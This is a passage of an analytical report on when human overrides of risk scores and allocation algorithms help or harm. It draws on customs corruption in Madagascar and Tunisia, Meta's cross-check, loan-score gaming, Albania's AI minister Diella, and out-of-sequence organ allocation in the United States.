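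The average covers very different situations. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI system, and worse than the AI system alone where the AI was more accurate. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* also reports that the combination did best in creative work, such as producing text and images, while AI alone was more effective for decisions.

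The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so their average result is weak evidence about current models. As models improve, people will be less accurate than the model in more tasks, and combining the two did worst in tasks of that kind. Current models can also read free text, including the notes in a bail file that the points formula ignored. The person's main remaining advantage would then be knowing facts that nobody has written down, or that she learns before they are added to the file.

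### When overrides have improved accuracy

Overrides have improved accuracy when the person knew a specific, relevant fact that the model lacked or had wrong. Allegheny's call workers could see correct records when the tool had faulty inputs, and the better bail judges used details that the formula did not include.

The fact must also predict the outcome, and a missing phone number did not. Angelova and colleagues cite two medical studies with contrasting results, though both concern treatment guidelines rather than models. Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more about when the guidelines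 did not apply.

The person must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The federal probation officers who raised risk levels for drug problems already in the score made this mistake, and so did the radiologists. A reviewer is more likely to avoid it if she knows what information the model already uses.

In principle, an organisation could give more discretion to people whose past overrides were accurate. Skill persisted among the bail judges. A judge who did one point worse than another, relative to the formula, in the first half of her cases was likely to do about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could not reliably estimate each judge's skill. An ordinary office will usually have fewer cases and no random assignment, so it may find it easier to learn which facts justify an override than which staff make good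 ones.

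## Favouritism and bribery, and where they go when overrides are closed

The better bail judges made safer decisions by using facts that the formula lacked. A customs inspector may also know facts that no risk score contains, such as which importers declare only half of what they ship. She can use that knowledge to collect the unpaid tax, or to decide whom to ask for a bribe. Supporters of strict adherence conclude that an organisation should take the override away from anyone with a reason to sell it. Its success depends on what the people who wanted the override do next.

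### When an override is worth selling

An official gains by selling an override when the bribe exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If b is the bribe, p is the chance that her employer finds out and F is what she would then lose, the condition is:

b > p × F

Suppose a risk model recommends opening a container, and an honest inspection would add $6,000 to the importer's tax bill. (All figures are invented.) The importer offers the inspector $1,000 to clear the container on its paperwork alone. She has a 2% chance of being caught and losing a job worth $30,000 to her. That is an expected loss of $600, so her expected gain from the bribe is $400. Some customs services also pay inspectors a share of the fines they impose. If an honest inspection would earn her $300 this way, her expected gain from the bribe falls to $100.

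Leaving that bonus aside, a 4% chance of detection would raise her expected loss to $1,200, and the $1,000 bribe would no longer be worth taking. But the override saves the importer $6,000, so he can offer more. If he has little fear of punishment, he will pay up to that amount, and the chance of detection would have to reach 20% (6,000 / 30,000) before every such bribe was not worth taking. How closely an organisation needs to check an override therefore depends on what the override is worth to the person who benefits, which may be far more than the usual bribe.

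The calculation assumes that the inspector would take any profitable bribe. Many officials would refuse, and those who accept are only guessing at p. The calculation also covers favouritism if b stands for whatever she feels she gains by helping a cousin. In that case p is usually lower, because there is no payment to trace.

In his 1988 book *Controlling Corruption*, the American economist Robert Klitgaard proposed that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. The inspector has a monopoly if the importer must deal with her, and discretion if she can clear the container on her own judgment. She is accountable if somebody checks what she did.

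Klitgaard's formula is useful as a checklist, but it can't be used for calculation because nobody can measure its three parts in the same units. It can also mislead about monopoly. If importers could choose among inspectors, honest importers could avoid those who demanded money, so there would be less extortion. But dishonest importers could look for inspectors willing to collude. In Madagascar, some customs brokers seem to have paid to choose their inspectors.

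### Choosing the inspector in Madagascar

Customs collected 48% of Madagascar's tax revenue in 2019, most of it at the main port, Toamasina. Importers there work through brokers, who register a declaration of the goods and their value. Software then assigns each declaration to the active inspector with the fewest waiting. This rule, which involves no machine learning, is supposed to stop brokers from choosing their inspector. The port manager can override an assignment, for example when an inspector is ill, and did so for 6% of declarations.

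*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether declarations were assigned to inspectors as if at random. If an inspector handles 6% of all declarations in a half-year, she should handle about 6% of each broker's. For a typical broker, who registered 173, that is about ten declarations, and she would rarely get more than 18 by chance. If she handled 35, somebody had probably arranged it. The researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times and flagged a broker and inspector only if the inspector handled more of the broker's declarations than in 99% of the simulations.

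About 10% of declarations went to an inspector who was handling an excessive share of that broker's declarations. These declarations had higher tax rates and risk scores than others, and lower prices than importers usually declared for the same goods, so they deserved closer inspection, but they got less. For every 10 percentage points by which an inspector's share of a broker's declarations exceeded the expected share, she cleared them 20% faster, or about four hours sooner. She was also 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average rate of 8%. These comparisons allow for differences in the goods, their risk scores, and the usual habits of each inspector and broker.

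Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the scheme, the steered declarations would have brought in 26% more tax and the port as a whole 3% more. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss. The inspectors most involved still collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because the declarations steered to them were so valuable. Ranking inspectors by revenue would therefore have rewarded those responsible for the largest losses.

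The researchers never saw anyone pay a bribe, but they ruled out several innocent explanations, including heavy workloads and inspectors who specialised in certain goods. They also looked at declarations that people had little reason to steer. The pattern appeared in none of the tax-exempt declarations and in only 1% of those from trusted importers whose goods skip inspection.

Overrides played a small part in the scheme. The port manager's reassignments made the pattern worse, but the software's initial assignments were already skewed, which points to the IT staff. An outside auditor found that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, although such accounts are normally needed only a few times a year. A reviewer who read only the port manager's overrides would have missed most of the steering.

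The low chance of punishment helps explain why inspectors risked taking bribes. They had a lot to lose if they were fired, since they earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's income per person, and received 5 to 20% of the fines they issued. But in a 2017 survey, only 6% of inspectors said that unethical conduct led to punishment.

### What happened when an outsider took over

After seeing early results, the head of customs punished several inspectors or pushed them to retire, and suspended the head of the IT department. On 18 November 2017, he had GasyNet, an outside contractor, start assigning declarations at random with its own software. Suspicious pairings almost disappeared, which is the best evidence that the earlier ones had been arranged deliberately.

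The pairings between brokers and inspectors returned about four months later. IT staff had found that they could switch off the notification sent to GasyNet when a broker registered a declaration. Declarations registered while it was off stayed in the old system, where staff could still choose the inspector. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7%, and these tended to go to the same inspectors as before. Only 36% of the withheld declarations went to an inspector who was handling too many of that broker's declarations, and some belonged to brokers who had just happened to register while the notification was off.

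These are the estimates for the two periods:

| | Before GasyNet | With GasyNet |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations apparently steered | about 10% | about 2.6% |
| Extra tax each would have yielded | $2,962 | $11,223 |
| Extra revenue for the port without the scheme | 3% | 2.6% |

The reform cut the number of steered declarations by about three-quarters but saved little of the money being lost, even though the second column includes the first four months, when there was hardly any steering. Part of the rise in the loss per declaration may come from a change in how the researchers identified steered declarations. Before GasyNet, they could identify only suspicious pairs, so their 10% includes declarations that reached the inspector by chance, which lower the average loss. With GasyNet, they knew which declarations staff had withheld.

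Another reason, suggested by the bribe calculation, is that a reform that makes corruption harder can remove the small cases and leave the large ones. Suppose it raises the expected penalty for those involved from $600 to $1,200. Favours worth less than $1,200 will stop, but a favour worth $6,000 will still leave $4,800 to share.

The new method also left more evidence, because GasyNet could compare the declarations it had assigned with those that cleared customs. The method still went undetected for about eight months. Better IT infrastructure eventually ended it.

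### Bribery that survived random assignment

Tunisia's customs service also uses a computer to assign officials at random, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with it. For *Corruption Dynamics in International Trade*, Leone, Grubman and Mbarek (2022) recruited 18 traders, who do the same job as Madagascar's brokers, and paid them to fill in a survey soon after each shipment cleared. Illicit money changed hands in 57% of transactions. The average bribe was $719 and the average tax evaded was $1,202, which suggests that officials took about 60% of the saving and traders kept the rest.

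This bribery was collusive. Traders could clear their goods by paying the full tax, but bribing officials was cheaper. Neither side had a reason to report the other, and the government, which bore the loss, did not know about the transaction. Leone and colleagues estimate that the bribery cost 0.7% of national income, or $80 per citizen.

Random assignment probably failed in Tunisia because so many officials would take a bribe that traders had little need to choose a particular official. In Madagascar, brokers had a reason to pay for a particular inspector only if some of the others would have refused a bribe. Chalendard and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any bribe paid to an inspector who got the case by chance, so the total loss to corruption at Toamasina may have been well above 3%.

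The Tunisian percentages come from 18 traders who agreed to report their own crimes, ten of whom supplied most of the data. The researchers found some of them through other traders, so the 57% figure may not hold for the whole country. The finding about relationships depends less on who took part, because the computer decided which official each trader met. The more often a trader and an official had worked together, the more tax they evaded and the smaller the bribe, because they trusted each other more. Experience with the same clients can therefore make an official a safer partner for a briber, even though it can also improve her judgment.

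### Favours that nobody pays for

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built a programme called cross-check to prevent wrongful removals. Meta removes an ordinary user's post as soon as its systems or moderators find that it breaks the rules. A post by a user on a cross-check list stays up until someone has reviewed it again, and that reviewer can override the decision to remove it.

The Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its content decisions, examined the programme in 2022. Meta was then acting against about 100 million pieces of content a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day, and a second review could catch some of them. But Meta had chosen many of the listed users for business reasons. Their posts also reached reviewers who could consider context and apply exceptions to the rules, while ordinary users' posts seldom reached such reviewers.

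The delay itself benefited listed users, because their posts stayed visible while Meta took more than five days on average to decide on them. In 2019, cross-check stopped moderators from removing nude photos of a woman that the footballer Neymar had posted, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Lincoln Daily News' *Meta Oversight Board calls for overhaul of controversial 'cross-check' system for VIPs*. Most of the harm in such a case happens before a reviewer reaches the right decision. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that the programme covered millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed.

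The favouritism was in the list, so every reviewer could have been honest. This favouritism differs from the case of the benefits officer and her cousin because it arguably served the organisation. Meta had a commercial interest in keeping celebrities and business partners happy, which conflicted with the rules it applied to everyone else. The Board asked whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions than Meta's normal checks, and Meta produced no evidence that it tracked this. Without that data, nobody could distinguish the mistakes the programme corrected from the violations it protected.

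Meta accepted many of the Board's 32 recommendations only in part. According to its replies, last updated in October 2024, it agreed to separate users listed for business reasons from those listed on human rights grounds "wherever possible", and to audit the lists every year. It also renamed the list-based review Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. It refused to let users apply for a place on the lists or to reveal who has one, because it feared that people would game or attack the system. That fear is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the lists have become fairer.

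Officials can also undo a strict rule by granting exceptions to it. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster studied government nurses in the Indian state of Rajasthan who often missed work. A charity recorded their attendance with machines that stamped the date and time, and the district administration agreed to punish the nurses with the worst records. The scheme used a rule to turn recorded absences into penalties and involved no prediction.

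At first the scheme worked very well. Then the local health administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence did not count, and within a year and a half the scheme had no effect. Some exemptions must have been genuine, because nurses also attend meetings and visit villages, but those duties do not explain why exemptions kept growing after the penalties began. A local official could approve one without a bribe, just to avoid a quarrel with a nurse she had to work with every week.

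The machines kept working throughout. The district had automated the attendance records, but the people who granted exceptions did not want to enforce attendance. Anyone who looked only at unexcused absences would have thought attendance was still better than before.

### Moving the favour into the data

An organisation could respond by allowing no exceptions. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied a European bank that came close to this. A scoring system used recorded facts to decide on consumer loans, and loan officers could not approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off. But the officers entered those facts, and the bank paid them according to how much they lent.

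If an applicant narrowly failed, an officer could change an entry and try again. For example, someone who scored 98 when the cut-off was 100 might score 101 once the officer had recorded lower living costs. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that officers made more attempts when an applicant was just below the cut-off, and that when the bank changed the cut-off, the extra attempts shifted to applicants just below the new one. Some changes must have corrected honest mistakes. But loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that officers were often entering information that was too favourable.

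The bank's records would show no overrides. This kind of manipulation is worse than an open override in one respect, because the bank also loses accurate data. It may use the false living costs to build its next scoring system. The officials in Dakar also corrupted their data, but through honest mistakes about cladding.

Doctors in Germany did something similar with more at stake. Eurotransplant, which allocates donated organs in Germany and several neighbouring countries, ranks liver patients partly by a formula that uses blood test results to estimate how soon they will die without a transplant. Patients on dialysis get a higher score. In 2012, investigators found that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported dialysis that never took place, which moved their patients up the list. Similar cases were found at other German hospitals.

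Eurotransplant's software applied the formula correctly to false data, and nobody there overrode the ranking. Patients elsewhere dropped down the list without knowing it. A doctor might falsify a record because her hospital wanted more transplants, or because she was desperate to save her patient. The surgeon at the centre of the Göttingen case was acquitted of attempted manslaughter, in a judgment that became final in 2017. By then, German lawmakers had made it a specific crime to falsify patient data for the waiting list.

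In both the bank and the transplant system, the people who supplied the facts cared about the result, and the system accepted what they entered. Taking away their right to override fixed neither problem. It probably made false entries more attractive, because an officer who thought the score was wrong had no honest way to act on that judgement. Cohen and colleagues gave the same reason for not banning overrides in American probation.

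### Who controls the machine

Albania's government promised to remove people from a much larger set of decisions. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. Rama said tenders would become "100 per cent free of corruption", according to CP24 (2025).

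The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reports that the prosecutors were investigating 12 of the agency's tenders because they suspected someone had chosen the winners in advance. Many of these contracts were for maintaining government servers.

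IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises the allegations. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped in 2025 to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. Prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two company owners, but had not indicted any of them by August 2026. The investigation was still under way in November and also covered a former head of the state intelligence service, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026).

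None of this is evidence that an AI system awarded a corrupt contract. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and its role in procurement is still mostly a plan. In November 2026, Rama said that work on a new electronic procurement system was about to begin. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the presentation, describes a system in which Diella would supervise the technical specifications, price ceilings and evaluation of bids. People would still make the decisions, which is far from what was originally promised.

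The plan does cover some steps that a narrower one would miss. An official who writes a specification that only one company can meet has chosen the winner before anyone compares the bids, so an incorruptible evaluator would not change the result. Rama also reported that contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If the prosecutors are right about AKSHI, some officials were rigging tenders when open exceptions to competition had become rare. The percentage could have fallen so far partly because corrupt officials no longer needed the exceptions, although we cannot judge from 12 suspect tenders at one agency how common this was.

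A model cannot be bribed, but the people who write its instructions, connect it to its data and decide when to switch it off can be. In Madagascar, the software was supposed to stop anyone from choosing inspectors, but the staff who maintained it gained that power. A procurement model would give its operators a similar opportunity, and each contract would be worth far more than a customs declaration. Operators who abused it would also be harder to catch than an official who overrides a recommendation, because a small change to how the model scores bids could favour one company in hundreds of tenders without a single override.

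Closing overrides can still reduce corruption if the other ways of getting the same result cost more or leave clearer evidence. In Jharkhand, using transaction records reduced grain diversion but did some harm to legitimate households. Senegal's audit score, by contrast, left the same inspectors in charge of the audits and did not reduce corruption. We think this evidence supports closing overrides that are easy to sell and hard to check, but not the claim that closing overrides ends corruption.

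### When favoured treatment carries information

An official who favours some people may know more about them. In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (2017), Raymond Fisman, Daniel Paravisini and Vikrant Vig studied an Indian bank that regularly moved its loan officers between branches, so whether borrowers got an officer of their own religion or caste did not depend on their finances.

Borrowers who shared the loan officer's background got more credit and pledged less collateral. This could reflect favouritism, but they also repaid better, and continued to after the officer had moved on. If officers had been lending to their own group regardless of risk, repayment should have got worse. Loan sizes within the group also varied more, as we'd expect if officers were better at telling reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. Fisman, Paravisini and Vig conclude that a shared background mainly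 helped officers get and interpret information.

Some borrowers may have repaid out of loyalty or social pressure, though that explanation fits less well with good repayment after the officer had left. Even if information explains the whole result, the arrangement can be unfair. A bank whose officers come mostly from a few groups will lend too little to everyone else, because nobody at the branch knows how to judge them. A rule against favourable treatment would make the bank miss good loans, while hiring officers from more backgrounds would extend the benefit to more borrowers.

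Chalendard and colleagues tested whether a similar explanation could account for what they saw in Madagascar, where inspectors might have learned which brokers were honest and so spent less time on their goods. When the researchers accounted for how many declarations the inspector had cleared for the same broker in the previous six months, the signs of special treatment barely changed. The favoured declarations were also riskier than average and lost the port more tax, whereas the favoured borrowers in India were more likely to repay.

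An office that suspects favouritism can make the same comparison by checking whether the favoured cases turn out better or worse than similar cases in which the decision-maker had no connection. A lender can compare only the loans it granted, because of the selective labels problem.

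## Overrides of the organ waiting list in the United States

The people who place donated organs in the United States have a good reason to depart from a computed ranking, but the freedom to do so also lets them favour someone. American organisations could do this by skipping the patients at the top of the list, whereas the German doctors had to falsify records to move their patients up the liver list.

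When an American becomes an organ donor at death, one of 55 regional organ procurement organisations recovers the organs and finds patients to receive them. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. For each organ, a computer produces a match run, which lists compatible patients in order of priority. According to HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*, the order depends on medical urgency, distance and other rules meant to ensure fairness. The algorithm is rule-based and doesn't use machine learning.

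The procurement organisation is supposed to offer the organ to patients in list order until one patient's doctors accept it on the patient's behalf. Allocation out of sequence means placing an organ in a way that departs from the match run and OPTN's allocation policy.

### Why anyone would skip a patient

A kidney deteriorates after surgeons remove it, even in cold storage. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) describes how this creates a conflict between fairness and avoiding waste. Every refusal takes time, and the longer a kidney has been cold, the more likely the next hospital is to refuse it too. Refusals that cite cold time rise noticeably about four hours after removal. By then, the organisation will have offered an at-risk kidney to, on average, fewer than 17 of the more than 200 transplant hospitals.

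The match run can also rank patients for a kidney that turns out to be worse than expected. Each donor's kidneys are scored on the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which uses facts known before surgeons remove them. A lower score means a better kidney, and younger patients get priority for those with low scores. If a biopsy then reveals damage, the order stays the same, so the organisation still has to offer the kidney to young patients whose doctors would rather wait for a better one.

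Suppose a kidney has been cold for ten hours, and the next 200 patients are at hospitals that have refused every similar kidney this year. The coordinator at the procurement organisation calls a hospital that would take it now for a patient at position 350. If the hospitals she skipped would all have refused the kidney, one more person gets a transplant and no other patient loses out. But if even one would have accepted it, she has taken the kidney from a patient whose turn it was and who will probably never find out.

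Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, found that nearly all out-of-sequence kidney offers were open offers, which let the hospital decide which of its patients gets the organ. So after the coordinator overrides the ranking between hospitals, the doctors can override it again among their own patients.

### How the exception became common

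Organisations allocated about 1% of organs out of sequence in 2019 and about 18% in 2024, according to *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025), a letter from the chair of the group OPTN set up to address the problem. Researchers have traced the rise separately for kidneys (*Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*), livers (*Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*; Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) and lungs (*Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*; Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The kidney range below comes from Liyanage and colleagues.

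| | Earlier share | Later share | Range between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 2.3% (2020) | 15.8% (2023) | 0% to 43% |
| Livers | 5% (2019) | 18% (2024) | 2% to 39% |
| Lungs | 4% (before the current ranking method) | 10% (under it) | 0% to 30% |

Differences between donors alone are unlikely to explain a range from 0% to 43%. Procurement organisations seem to have differed widely on when skipping was acceptable, so a patient's chance of being skipped depended partly on where the donor died.

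Liyanage and colleagues also looked at refusals before organisations left the list. Hospitals had already declined 33% of these kidneys at least 100 times, and at least ten hospitals had declined 51% of them. Another 4.5% had no in-sequence refusals. A hundred refusals may represent little effort, because procurement organisations often send a hundred or more offers in one round, as the chair of OPTN's kidney committee noted in a meeting summarised by OPTN (2025). The number of hospitals is therefore a better guide. On that measure, the case that a kidney needed rescuing was fairly strong for about half of them and much weaker for the 4.5%, although a terrible biopsy result could justify urgency before any hospital refuses.

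The donors of out-of-sequence kidneys were more often older, diabetic or hypertensive, which suggests that organisations mostly skipped patients when a kidney really was harder to place. But *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that 41% of the out-of-sequence kidneys it studied had a KDPI below 50%, which puts them in the better half of donor kidneys.

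### Did skipping save kidneys?

The proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-sequence transplants increased nearly ninefold, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman's summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. If skipping patients prevents waste, more skipping should have led to fewer discarded organs, other things being equal. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* uses the same trend to answer people who defend skipping as a way to avoid waste.

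The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because procurement organisations were also recovering many more poor-quality organs. Suppose they recover 800 ordinary kidneys and 200 poor ones in a year, and discard 10% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the poor ones. They discard 200 of the 1,000, or 20%. A few years later they recover 800 ordinary kidneys and 500 poor ones, and skipping has cut the discard rate for poor ones to 50%. They now discard 330 of the 1,300, or about 25%. The overall discard rate rose even though skipping saved 50 kidneys that year.

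Comparing procurement organisations avoids some of this problem. Henson and colleagues found no correlation between how often an organisation placed livers out of sequence and its donor yield. This is evidence against the idea that skipping patients saves many livers from going unused. But some organisations may skip patients more often because their donors' livers are harder to place, which could hide a benefit.

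Liyanage and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from OPTN's data how skipping affects organ use. One reason is that OPTN doesn't record open offers that no hospital accepts, as Ashlagi and Roth point out, so researchers can see the skips that ended in a transplant but not how often an organisation skipped patients and the organ still went unused.

### Two kidneys from one donor

Most donors give two kidneys of similar quality, so comparing how each was placed is a better test of whether poor quality explains out-of-sequence placement. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, discusses a study of 8,544 donors with at least one kidney transplanted out of sequence. In 50.5% of cases, the procurement organisation placed the other kidney by following the match run. Since the two kidneys were probably similar, it seems doubtful that the one placed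 out of sequence was too poor to place in the ordinary way.

Organisations also began leaving the list much earlier, at a median position of 28 among these split pairs in 2024, compared with 393 in 2020. The number of hospitals that had received an offer by that point in the list fell less, from 14 to 10. Refusals from ten hospitals can be a serious warning that a kidney will go unused. In research that Ashlagi and Roth cite, 28% of kidneys went unused overall, but 88% did when five hospitals had each refused the kidney for several patients at once before surgeons recovered it. Leaving the list at position 28 therefore does not prove that coordinators skipped patients without evidence, although in every split pair somebody on the list accepted the other kidney.

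It is harder to explain where the second kidneys went as an effort to rescue them. Sending the second kidney to the hospital that had just accepted the first would often be quickest, but 85.7% went elsewhere. They travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for the first kidneys, and spent longer in cold storage. The reasons doctors recorded for refusing them were not mainly about the donor or the organ, though many were recorded only as "Other".

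Patients and transplanted kidneys survived about equally well in both groups. This is reassuring for the recipients, but it does not show whether skipping was justified, because neither group includes the patients who lost their turn.

The comparison covers only split pairs, which made up 38.2% of out-of-sequence transplants by the end of the study. It excludes donors whose kidneys both went out of sequence, where genuine rescues are probably most common. It is good evidence that organisations often skipped patients unnecessarily, but much weaker evidence about the other out-of-sequence transplants.

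Lung transplants fit the rescue explanation better. Halpern and colleagues studied 7,914 of them, of which 558 were out of sequence. The out-of-sequence lungs had poorer oxygen measurements and had travelled further, and their recipients were less likely to have needed intensive care beforehand. We would expect this if coordinators were looking for patients who could cope with poorer lungs. But the match run gives priority to urgent cases, so a sicker patient may also have been passed over each time.

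### Who gained

Patients who received out-of-sequence kidneys were better off than others in several ways. In the split pairs, 29.1% of them had private insurance, compared with 23.0% of those who received the partner kidney, and 17.1% had a transplant before needing dialysis, compared with 10.2%. They were also more often White or Asian and had more education.

Studies differ on the sex and ethnicity of recipients. Liyanage and colleagues found that recipients were more likely to be female than the patients they displaced, while the paired study found more men. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* study found more Hispanic recipients, but Liyanage and colleagues found that the hospitals receiving a disproportionate share had fewer Hispanic patients on their waiting lists. These differences may be due to the studies' different comparison groups. All three studies found that recipients tended to be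 older.

The age difference may be reasonable. A 70-year-old may do better with a mediocre kidney now than with a good one in four years, and Ashlagi and Roth suggest giving older patients priority for mediocre kidneys. The difference in private insurance has no similar justification, but it could arise unintentionally if open offers go to large hospitals that accept difficult kidneys quickly and those hospitals happen to have wealthier patients. Liyanage and colleagues found that out-of-sequence kidneys went disproportionately to busier hospitals, and to hospitals whose waiting lists had more White and more educated patients.

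These disparities are demonstrated, but the offer records do not contain motives, so they cannot establish favouritism. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* cites reporting by *The New York Times* that clinicians partly drove the rise by putting favouritism and ease ahead of fairness. Those are very different motives. A coordinator who always calls the same hospital because it answers the phone is acting out of convenience rather than favouritism, though the patients she skips lose just as much.

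The most specific official concern appears in a footnote to a directive from HRSA (2025). In November 2024, members of OPTN's compliance committee discussed a procurement organisation that had sent organs out of sequence to a local hospital with which its chief executive had business ties. They thought the number sent this way was concerning for potential "organ diversion", but they had not established that anyone had diverted an organ.

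Yu mentions that her group's other papers found recurring relationships between particular procurement organisations and hospitals, some of them far apart. The Madagascar researchers looked for a similar pattern among customs brokers and inspectors, but they could compare it with the pairings expected from random assignment. Recurring pairs are weaker evidence of wrongdoing in kidney allocation, because a coordinator has a legitimate reason to keep calling hospitals that accept offers.

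### The organisations' defence

In a reply to HRSA's directive, OPTN (2025) blames the allocation system, which its operations committee considers unequipped to handle increasingly complex donors. The committee describes allocating organs out of sequence as "an attempt to decrease the non-use of organs" while serving patients' interests. It also cites a study in which the organisations that skipped patients most often had lower-quality kidneys and did more biopsies.

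The procurement organisations' trade body, AOPO, makes a related complaint about how the government grades its members. The Medicare agency, which certifies them, measures how many donors and transplants each produces. AOPO's *Public Statement* says that procurement organisations don't control whether a hospital accepts an organ, and that regulators have pushed them to recover more organs while the share going unused has increased.

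The government's guidance on the rules was also hard to follow. When procurement organisations told the Medicare agency that they sometimes ran out of time to place organs, it replied that the constraints of the allocation system were no excuse, and pointed to a federal rule that lets hospitals give an organ that would otherwise go to waste to any suitable patient. In 2025 HRSA, which is part of the same government department, told OPTN that this rule does not authorise procurement organisations to skip anyone. It applies only to a hospital that already has an organ and finds that the intended patient cannot use it.

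The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since both refer to hospitals. But an organisation that complained about running out of time and got that answer could easily have concluded that the government wanted the organ placed by any means. This defence explains why a coordinator would go outside the list to place a kidney that many hospitals had refused. It is a much weaker explanation for the 4.5% that nobody had refused, or for why the second kidney of a pair so often travelled further than the first.

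### Records that hide the skipped patient

When a procurement organisation skips a patient, it enters a bypass code to say why. Code 863, for example, means it was trying to place the organ quickly, and code 799 means "other", with a space to explain. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* searched American kidney transplants from 2021 to 2023 for cases logged under "other" whose written explanation clearly described allocation out of sequence. There were 122 in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when they made up 12% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. Five procurement organisations accounted for 66% of the 2023 cases.

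A count of only the specific codes would have missed these transplants. There may be more of them, since the study could not identify entries with vague explanations. The kidneys identified were slightly better than those logged correctly, with a median KDPI of 51% against 55%. Some organisations may have used "other" to avoid attention, though staff trying to hide a skip probably wouldn't describe it in the next box. Careless habits at a few organisations could produce the same figures. OPTN noted in its reply that "other" also has innocent uses. For instance, an organisation that reruns the match may use the code for patients whose hospitals refused the organ the first time.

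Another practice causes skipped patients to be recorded as refusals. HRSA (2025) passed on an account of it from Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation. When a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to another, the procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no". The final record keeps only the latest response, so it shows a refusal that never happened and omits the hospital's decision to choose someone else.

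Mid-America Transplant volunteered this information, and HRSA had heard similar reports from others. Nobody knows how common the practice is. Because of it, some of the refusals that researchers count may not be refusals, including some that seem to show that an organisation tried the list before leaving it.

### From directive to draft rules

HRSA began its inquiry in August 2024 after a complaint. At the same time, HRSA (2024) told OPTN to delay planned trials of "rescue pathways", which would have set official conditions for placing difficult organs faster. The delay made sense if the trials risked adding to the problem, but it also held back a lawful alternative to informally skipping patients on the list.

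HRSA issued the directive on 21 February 2025, telling OPTN to plan an audit of the "other" codes, write clearer codes, define what counts as an offer, and prohibit offers made to hospitals instead of individual patients. HRSA also asked for a tool to show the public how often patients lose organs they had matched with. It was concerned that some coordinators were making offers by text message and on personal phones, where neither HRSA nor OPTN could see them. In its March reply, OPTN estimated that new codes would take 14 to 19 months after approval, and new rules on offers 19 to 36 months.

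OPTN's kidney committee had been developing a national fast track for hard-to-place kidneys. HRSA (2025) objected in July that nobody could audit it, because the system did not reliably record how long a kidney had been cold when it was first offered out of sequence. OPTN merged the project into other work in August.

On 27 August 2025, HRSA launched a public dashboard that tracks out-of-sequence allocations. Their share was 15.2% in June 2025. HRSA also sends OPTN a monthly report on each procurement organisation. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, which describes a made-up organisation, compares each hospital's share of the out-of-sequence organs with its share of all organs. One hospital in the sample receives 6.4% of the out-of-sequence organs but 2.7% of all organs. The report also lists how readily nearby hospitals accept organs, which helps to distinguish a hospital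 that gets special treatment from one that simply accepts organs more often.

These tools replaced monthly reviews of individual cases. HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* explains that the reviews had not led OPTN to take meaningful action against organisations that broke the rules. A monthly report can reveal a suspicious pattern that a reviewer of single cases would miss, but someone still has to check the files of the organisations that stand out to determine whether a particular patient should have been skipped.

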